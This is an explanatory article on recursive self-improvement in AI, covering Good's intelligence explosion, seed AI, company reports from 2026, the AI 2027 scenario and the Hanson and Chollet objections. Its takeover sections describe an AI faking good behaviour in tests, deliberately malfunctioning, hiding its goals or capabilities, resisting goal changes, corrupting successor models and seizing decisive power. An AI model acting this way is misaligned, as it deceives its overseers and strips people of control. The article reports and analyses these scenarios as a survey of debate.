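# Recursive self-improvement in AI: apocalyptic and modest visions, and what researchers agree on

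## What does it mean for AI to improve itself recursively?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence helps build more capable AI, and the gains feed into the next round. People may do part of the work in each round, or none of it. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. It became practical in the 2020s, when large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can now write software and operate computers) began to do some of the work at the companies that make them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described that work as progress toward RSI in its essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did the same three months later in *Research acceleration* (2026).

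Researchers disagree about where recursive self-improvement leads. In the apocalyptic vision, AI eventually improves itself without people and its capabilities grow explosively, perhaps ending in catastrophe. In the modest vision, it speeds up ordinary research for a while and then meets diminishing returns. A fair part of the disagreement is over terms, because the two sides use the same words for different things.

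### How a new model comes about

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. It usually starts with an idea, such as a different way to wire the network or a new scheme for rewarding correct answers during training. Researchers write the code and, because a full-sized trial costs too much, first test the idea on small models, looking for a gain that seems likely to survive at scale. Other teams meanwhile assemble the data, which may be text, code, worked problems or simulated tasks for the model to practise on. Ideas that do well in the small experiments go into a large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Researchers then test what the new model can do and whether it behaves safely, and the results prompt new ideas. Every step uses compute,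 the processing power available for training models and running experiments. Compute depends on chip factories and power supplies that take years to expand.

AI can now help at nearly all of these points, though very unevenly. It does most in coding. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. AI also helps to keep training runs going. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate with little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found models helping with other tasks. Some generate the data on which they then train, and some grade other models' answers. AlphaEvolve,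 a Google DeepMind system that searches for new algorithms, has found some that are used in the infrastructure of AI development.

AI contributes least to choosing what to work on. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) by a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI R&D into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of it. The measure roughly counts text, so it probably understates the importance of decisions, because a one-line choice of direction can matter more than ten thousand lines of code. Still, both companies report that their own people set the priorities. Skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, as distinct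 from carrying them out, is called research taste.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, according to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good thought science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

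Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, stated the argument in the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes that condition. An article in Gizmodo observed that discussions of artificial intelligence rarely leave out Good's argument.

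Good's premises imply a machine that can design a better machine, but they don't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow. His definition doesn't specify how much better the second machine would be or how long it would take to build, and if each improvement were harder than the last, progress could tail off. Good had already allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought it "odds on" that none existed. His 1965 argument also starts with a machine that already beats every person at every mental task, whereas AI companies now want to know whether much less capable systems can start the process of recursive self-improvement.

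Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed in a mailing-list exchange to have coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it (Yudkowsky, 1999). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it more fully as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent extremely quickly and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. A seed AI could start out with little intelligence. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagines a program of minimal intelligence that reaches the human level only after many rounds of rewriting.

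*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in how well it does its tasks. This distinction may be the lasting part of his contribution.

### What has to improve

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put that distinction into a formula. They call whatever does the improving the Improver: the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them, selects among them and applies them. Then, at version k of the system,

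Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on how well it did, and I is the Improver. In ordinary machine learning X changes and I stays put. A chess program that learns by a fixed procedure gets better at chess with every round and no better at training chess programs. Improvement becomes recursive when I gets better too. At an AI company the Improver consists of the researchers, their tools and their current models, so a new model that debugs training code better than the old one raises I. A new model that merely writes better sonnets leaves I where it was.

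Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had made a similar distinction. Zhang and colleagues summarize his scheme as having three levels. In self-modification, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI, but that judgment covers only the AI system itself. The case is less clear if the Improver includes the company and its staff, because a better model makes that larger Improver better at some of its work.

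AI can improve itself recursively without any one program rewriting its own code. The idea of a program that does so comes from seed AI, and it fits language models badly. The program that runs a language model is fairly short. The model's abilities sit in its weights, which a training run produces and which no human or machine writes line by line. In today's AI companies, one version of a model helps people write the code, prepare the data and monitor the training run for a separate successor, while the old version stays unchanged. Good had already allowed for both self-modification and replacement in 1962. He remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He added that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition"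 whether they were one machine or many. Alexey Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* divides the possibilities into some 30 sublevels, ranging from hardware to learning to the master algorithm. He expects diminishing returns at each level, but thinks that gains on different levels could multiply one another.

Recursive improvement can continue forever and still have a limit. Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of ability and builds a successor that scores 110. Further improvements are harder to find, so the next successor gains 5 points, the one after that 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every version builds a better version, but none reaches 120. Whether AI development behaves like this depends on how quickly research problems get harder, which is a separate matter from any formal limits on what a program can do for itself. Small-scale loops often level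 off. Zhang and colleagues cite Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains flatten after a few rounds.

### Five claims

Talk of RSI tends to slide between five claims, here in rising order of strength:

1. **AI assists research.** Researchers and engineers get more done with AI than without it.
2. **AI automates research.** AI does the work of AI researchers and engineers, whether or not progress accelerates as a result.
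3. **A total recursive system exists.** An AI system carries out every step of making its successor, repeatedly, with no human contribution.
4. **Acceleration sustains itself.** AI progress keeps speeding up through the feedback loop alone, with no growth in compute or human staff.
5. **An intelligence explosion follows.** AI capability rises rapidly, in a self-reinforcing way, far beyond the human level.

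Evidence for one of these is not yet evidence for the next. For example, evidence that AI assists with research does not yet show that it can automate research. Coding agents have become so good at troubleshooting OpenAI's research systems that one team has stopped holding the sessions where it helped colleagues with their experiments. Yet when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the cases.

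Research that AI largely automates can also fall well short of a total recursive system. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were also answering a single research question, a much smaller task than producing the next Claude.

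If a total recursive system built a successor every six months without help, and each successor scored 10 points higher on the scale used above, its ability would eventually pass any given level, but it would improve at a constant rate. Progress could even slow down if each advance required more experiments than the last while the stock of chips stayed the same. Anthropic expects the pace of a fully recursive loop to depend entirely on the available compute and on how fast AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

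Self-sustaining acceleration may be too slow to count as an explosion. If the loop alone raised the pace of progress by 2% a year, the pace would take 35 years to double. A faster acceleration could still reach a limit not far above human ability.

The list is not a timetable either. Anthropic describes more than one possible future, and thinks the evidence points to one in which AI companies make compounding gains while people continue to set research directions and judge results. If those gains compounded fast enough, an intelligence explosion could in principle begin with people still involved, and a total recursive system might come later or not at all.

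### Has it already begun?

The answer depends on who is using the term. Anthropic reserves recursive self-improvement (RSI) for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI has used the term more loosely. In November 2025 its *AI progress and recommendations* spoke of getting closer to systems capable of RSI, as if RSI were still to come. By June 2026 the company was reporting "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In September it was measuring its progress toward RSI and reserving "full RSI" for the end point. DeepLearning.AI sets the most demanding standard of the three, requiring AI systems to oversee, design and engineer their own improvement in a loop that, once begun, "continues ad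 infinitum". By that standard, the article calls RSI distant.

Others define RSI differently. Fortune (2026) describes it as the use of AI models to design and build the next generation "with little human intervention", but doesn't specify how little. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by how the results are checked. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. In open-ended RSI, it also changes the standards or the process by which it improves, without any fixed outside reference. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

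Each of these definitions can be applied to the fact that models now write most of the code at the companies that train them.

| Source | What counts as RSI | Do today's practices qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy | No |
| OpenAI | A matter of degree, with "full RSI" at the far end | Early signs |
| *RSI Is the New AGI* | Systems manage their own improvement in a loop that never stops | No, and the prospect is distant |
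| Fortune | Models design and build the next generation with little human intervention | Arguable |
| Chen and colleagues | A system changes itself and its own standards of improvement | Rarely, if at all |

In the broad sense, where AI need only contribute to the loop, RSI is under way. A company that reports signs of RSI and one that denies it exists may therefore agree on what their models do but define the term differently. Some definitions add further conditions, such as LessWrong's account of seed AI, which requires artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, but its definitions also conflict.

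### Four questions inside the two visions

The labels "apocalyptic" and "modest" each combine answers to four separate questions: how autonomous the self-improvement loop becomes, how fast progress is, how far it can go, and how harmful the outcome is. A person can consistently give an apocalyptic answer to one question and a modest answer to another.

Good expected an explosion with a very high ceiling, and he welcomed it. In his 1962 essay, he described medicine making "giant strides every month", and he opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yudkowsky, whose default scenario in 2001 was even faster, thought the outcome could be enormously good or enormously bad, depending on how the first such system was designed.

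AI could cause harm without being fully autonomous. Even for a future in which people still direct the research, Anthropic warns of authoritarian governments watching whole populations and of manipulation tailored to each person on a scale no human team could match. Faster work inside a laboratory also need not speed up what happens outside it. Anthropic argues in the same essay that even a fully recursive system could not discover what a drug does over decades of use without waiting those decades.

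Claims about harm need the most additional argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the path to catastrophe into steps and argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. They also distinguish three outcomes that discussions of AI risk often merge: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last might happen without a sudden disaster if people gradually handed decisions to machines until they had no realistic way to take them back, so it could follow from slow progress as well as fast. Extinction is harder to argue for because human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and they cannot do that by measuring how fast AI research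 is going.

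## What does the apocalyptic vision claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

In the apocalyptic vision, AI research becomes self-reinforcing once machines do most of it, until some AI far exceeds human ability and people lose control of their future. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the bleakest version. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when or how this would happen, and they compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

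Much of the reasoning behind that conclusion is older. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, dealt mainly with how fast a self-improving AI could grow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom covered both growth and control a year later (Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, also warned that many of his points were "probably wrong"). Put together, the three works need roughly seven premises. Four concern feasibility:

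1. AI becomes able to do the research that produces better AI.
2. The improvements feed back strongly enough for self-sustaining acceleration.
3. The acceleration carries AI far beyond human ability before it meets a limit.
4. One AI, or one project, gets so far ahead that nobody else can stop it.

The other three concern goals and control:

5. The leading AI's goals differ from what people want in ways that matter.
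6. Pursuing those goals leads it to take resources or power that people need.
7. People fail to notice in time, or notice and cannot correct it.

If each of the seven premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all seven are true is about 21%. At 95% each, it is about 70%. Neither number is the probability of catastrophe, because a disaster could happen even if some of the premises are false.

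A reader can accept either group without the other. Yudkowsky asked readers in 2013 to consider the growth question separately from the AI's goals, and said a very fast takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing". Good welcomed the intelligence explosion he predicted. Someone can also consistently think that any very capable AI would be hard to control while doubting that the feedback loop will ever run away.

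### Could the loop take off?

Yudkowsky thinks a machine much less intelligent than Good's ultraintelligent machine could start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human brains, so the process that designs an intelligent system need not itself be very intelligent. As an upper bound on the threshold for an explosion, he imagines an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on computer science at great speed and in many copies. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guesses that the threshold is well below this, but well above a program that only makes other programs run faster. Twelve years later, he and Soares still write that they don't know where it is.

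Yudkowsky illustrates the strength of the feedback with an example from nuclear physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, which was slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, the corresponding unknowns are how much further improvement each improvement yields and how long each round takes. If the ratio is below one, progress slows to a stop. If it is slightly above one, the result might look like faster economic growth. Yudkowsky reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for ratios well above one with short delays.

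Yudkowsky expects the explosion partly because of human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept improving over a few million years without each step taking ten times as long as the last, which suggests that intelligence does not get exponentially harder to increase. People also couldn't reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky calls his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified", and he grants that natural selection and engineers find different things difficult. The record is therefore evidence against the view that returns must collapse quickly, but it can't be used to work out the ratio for an AI company.

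Bostrom instead argues that the speed of improvement depends on how much skilled effort goes in and how hard the system is to improve, which he calls its "recalcitrance". He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A single missing insight might hold AI back for years, so that finding it would lift the system from below human ability to far above it. Extra hardware might help a great deal. Or an AI might learn to read as well as a ten-year-old and then read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. He concludes that a takeoff, if one occurs, "will likely be explosive", though he admits that there is no historical precedent.

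The library example is out of date. Language models are now trained on a large part of the internet long before they can match people at research, so they have already made much of that easy gain. The missing insight remains possible, but it is hard to find evidence for or against an idea that nobody has had.

There seems to be plenty of room for improvement above the human level. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to match each firing, they calculate, a machine could think some 10,000 times faster than a person. It could also copy itself, test changes on the copies and restore the original if they failed. They accept that physical limits would eventually stop the improvement, but compare it to a supernova, which has a maximum temperature and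 still vaporises nearby planets. Their calculation only covers thinking speed, though. If a training run takes a month, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for the result, unless it finds a way to do without the run.

### What would a decisive lead take?

Bostrom calls the lead in the fourth premise a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Fast growth makes such a lead easier to get. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one seven days behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by little more than 1%. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable.

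Without such speed, a single project would struggle to outgrow everyone else. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

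Ideas also spread between AI projects. Yudkowsky describes a world in which many projects trade improvements, so that those behind keep catching up and no single system pulls far ahead. He thinks this is less likely than a single winner, though the economist Robin Hanson persuaded him to take it somewhat more seriously. This world might not be safe for people either. AIs could share better algorithms with each other, but nobody could install those algorithms in a human brain, so people might fall behind the AIs as a group. People could therefore lose control even if the argument's fourth premise is false.

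### Why would it turn against people?

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If a machine is extremely good at working out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, connecting its answers to its actions makes it a capable agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that human values are too complicated to compress into an instruction such as "make humans happy". Bostrom gives the example of an AI told to please its project's sponsor. It does good work until it discovers a more effective method, which is to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

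The 2025 book adds an argument from how companies make AI today. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well, so engineers don't write its goals into it, and nobody understands how the weights produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and predict that they will have strange preferences that only loosely resemble what the engineers intended. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, objects that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI by hand. She adds that models trained on human writing might pick up human values from it. Yudkowsky's consistency doesn't refute the new argument, since different arguments can support the same conclusion, but it does suggest that the facts about modern training contribute less to his confidence than their prominence in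 the book implies.

An AI with strange preferences would be harmless if it needed few resources to satisfy them, so the sixth premise also rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal is helped by having more matter, energy and computing power, and by preventing anyone from changing that goal. An AI could therefore harm people by taking what they depend on, even if harming them was not its goal. The argument is much stronger for an AI that pursues its goal without limit than for one that does a task and stops, and it is an open question which kind training will produce.

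People would presumably try to test for all this, but the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes how the tests could mislead them. In his scenario, smarter machines cause fewer accidents for years, so people conclude that smarter machines are safer. An advanced AI then behaves impeccably in a closed test environment because it calculates that this will get it released. Once nobody can stop it, it acts on its real goals. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. An AI might even malfunction on purpose, so that engineers draw false lessons and trust its successor.

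If that is right, good behaviour from a weaker AI is poor evidence about a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity gets only one real attempt. Collier replies that this follows only if the dangerous AI differs radically from the ones people can study first, which she thinks requires a sudden jump in capability. The book barely argues for such a jump. Responding to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said his case doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but she disagrees.

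### Sudden or gradual?

Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with Hanson in 2008. Christiano later took over the gradual side, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers his exchanges with Yudkowsky. Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows by a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even the gradual view predicts faster change than anyone alive has seen. Bostrom would call a takeoff lasting a few years "moderate", since he reserves "slow" for decades or longer. Christiano also gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

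His main reason is that useful inventions usually have slightly worse predecessors. Before any AI is great at improving AI, others that are mediocre at it will already have sped up research. Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops don't behave so smoothly. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. He thinks a mediocre self-improver might well come before a great one, but perhaps by only five days.

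They also disagree about what primate evolution implies for AI. The number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to science and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky expects something similar in AI. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, so a large and easy gain went unused until humans happened upon it. AI companies are constantly looking for useful intelligence, so they should leave fewer such gains undiscovered. The essay calls this argument persuasive and adds that research can be partly automated, since interns in many laboratories do much of the work while a professor solves the hardest problems.

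Events since then fit Christiano's account of the early stages. AI companies have had a long period of partial help from AI, which does a large share of their coding but makes very few of their decisions. But Yudkowsky also expects steady progress until the jump, so steady progress can't refute him. The two struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, and eventually bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The essay had suggested in advance that such a result should move opinion only "a little" towards Yudkowsky.

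Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 would lead to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 would change society completely, even though the growth rate is the same. Regulation could also hide progress by delaying visible uses such as self-driving cars, and an AI could hide it by pretending to be weaker than it is.

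A gradual takeoff gives people time to test weaker systems and involve governments. It also spreads powerful AI among many competing companies and states, and nobody could slow them all down. One commenter quoted at the end of the essay finds Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. Plans made today could become useless as partial breakthroughs change the situation. Relatively stupid systems could cause a disaster before superintelligence arrives, and if people dealt with those systems, they would still have to face superintelligence.

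### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

The best-known attempt to put dates on this argument is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month and estimates how much the company's AI speeds up research at each stage.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress |
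|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants help with research | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | A model matches top human experts at research engineering, with the research taste of a mediocre scientist | 3 times |
| March 2027 | A superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | AIs do most of the research and people mainly manage them | A week of progress overnight |
| September 2027 | An AI surpasses every human at AI research | 50 times |

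The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, because AI assistance does little to speed up the supply of chips. If half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from growing compute, the early-2026 multiplier would raise the overall pace by 25%. At a multiplier of 50, a year's worth of algorithmic ideas would arrive in about a week. The multiplier is no higher, despite hundreds of thousands of fast-thinking copies, because the authors assume that a shortage of compute for experiments holds them back.

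The story splits in October 2027, when the company must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to have the wrong goals. In one ending, it keeps racing a Chinese rival and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. Its AI, which has been concealing its goals, eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to models it can monitor better. It reaches superintelligence later and keeps control, though a small committee ends up with enormous power. The feasibility premises hold in both endings, which differ in the AI's goals and in whether the company keeps control of it.

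The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median estimate had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In December the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

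Observers disagree about how well the scenario has held up. On the favourable reading, it predicted that in 2026 AI would take over much of the coding while people kept setting the direction, and Anthropic and OpenAI now describe their own work in much the same way. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on pace, while the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind.

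On the sceptical reading, the scenario is about the speed of research, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to that speed. The January 2027 milestone is a month away, yet OpenAI's agents still often need human help with tasks that would take a person a working day or less, which is far from matching the best human engineers. The leap in research speed from 4 times to 50 times in six months, which makes the scenario apocalyptic, is also still entirely in the future. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have forecast coding tools well, but that only slightly supports their prediction of the leap.

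### Why speed itself might be dangerous

Some dangers of RSI don't require an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines RSI broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work, and gives four reasons to think it might be extremely dangerous.

Ord argues that RSI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Capabilities would advance faster, but safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's efforts to understand and respond might not keep up. He also warns that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all later AIs, because it would be helping to build them. Larger jumps between released models would take away the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A few months' head start over a rival would also give a company a wider lead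 in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The first of these reasons depends on AI helping safety research less than it helps capabilities. That isn't certain, since Anthropic's agents have already worked on a safety problem with some success. Public deliberation is harder to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) considers a century of technological progress squeezed into a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the problems that would arrive in quick succession. If the century took five years, a law that needed two years to pass would take effect after the equivalent of forty years of ordinary change. Ord suggests that companies or governments might respond by limiting how much capability can rise per month, or by requiring pauses at set levels.

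## What does the modest vision claim?

People expect a modest outcome for different reasons. Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull far ahead of the rest, which the apocalyptic argument requires. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, doubts that the feedback loop can keep accelerating. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that advances in the laboratory take decades to change the world outside it. Others want to keep people involved in the loop, and still others think the loop is already running, but slowly. These views can be right or wrong independently. For example, Hanson could be right that many companies will share the gains even if Chollet is wrong about how fast the gains will come.

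### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the two men's 2008 debate, which Hanson began by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

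Hanson grants that tools often improve one another, but he argues that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team gave a thousand computer professionals their first look at a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project that improved itself in secret would miss most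 of these small insights.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse makes editing a document easier, but the designer of the next tool still has the same brain, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be changing the designer. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

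In notes of a conversation with Hanson, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) also objected that people might not have to supply the thousands of details. A few insights could let an AI learn quickly and then work out the rest itself. The finished system would be as complicated as Hanson expects, but it might arrive suddenly.

Evidence from language models gives each side some support. A fairly simple network that learned to predict text also learned grammar, chemistry and programming without anyone writing rules for them, which fits Open Philanthropy's objection. But companies have made those models useful through many separate improvements to data, training and software, and several companies have kept pace with one another. Hanson argued in 2008 that leads stay small when competitors can easily learn from each other. AI companies learn from each other through published papers, released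 models and staff who change jobs, so his argument would weaken if a company kept its best models and methods to itself.

### Chollet's two arguments

Chollet has argued that discovery gets harder and that people misunderstand what intelligence is. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) notes that the number of scientists and the power of their computers grew exponentially in the twentieth century, but judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. He thinks this is because the first people in a field make the easy and important discoveries. To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random importance and difficulty, in which each researcher in turn picks the most valuable set they have time for. The first researcher's work was worth 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

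He then imagines an AI that does AI research and builds every finding into itself. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next one, but is also worth less than the one before. If the value falls by a constant factor f each time, the AI's rate of progress after N discoveries is roughly

C · K · s / (T · fᴺ)

where K is the value of the first discovery, T is how long it took, s is how strongly knowledge speeds up research, and C is the total that all the discoveries add up to. Because f is greater than 1, C is finite, so the AI can never become more than a certain amount faster, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. Chollet calculates that exponentially growing computing power could rescue it, but might do no more than keep progress steady.

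The result depends on the assumption that discoveries lose value by a constant percentage. If the nth discovery were worth 1/√n times the first, the same loop would produce steady progress without any extra computing power. If the decline were even slower, progress would accelerate. Chollet's simulation doesn't show which assumption is right. The value of a researcher's work drops by 61% from the first to the second, but by only 21% from the second to the third. He describes the model as coming from "a random blog" and leaves others to gather the data. The writer Ramez Naam has made a similar numerical argument.

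In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues that no intelligence is truly general, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He also argues that brains depend on their surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and exceptionally clever people don't take over the world. Most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, computers and institutions, so civilisation has already been improving itself recursively, and Chollet sees no reason why better brains would change the pace. He adds that when one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

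Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the no free lunch theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without any patterns. In our world, someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times should bet on heads again. People can also walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it. No exceptional person, he wrote, had a brain 100 times larger than normal, and if what such people achieved marked the limit of intelligence, then what the cleverest chimpanzee achieved would prove that nobody could build a rocket. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it.

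AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can excel without learning from human culture. It is much weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because Go has fixed rules, a program can play a game very quickly, and the result is clear immediately. Training runs are slow, and their results are harder to judge.

Yudkowsky also cites world GDP as a counterexample to Chollet's claim that recursively improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice. GDP does contradict the claim as stated, but economic growth has drawn on ever more people and machines, and Chollet's model allows for faster progress when inputs grow. The two disagree less about science than their tone implies. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, though he blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single AI. He also guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times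 faster, progress might speed up only 50-fold because they would have to wait for experiments. On that guess, bottlenecks could waste 95% of the extra thinking speed and progress would still be far faster than it is now.

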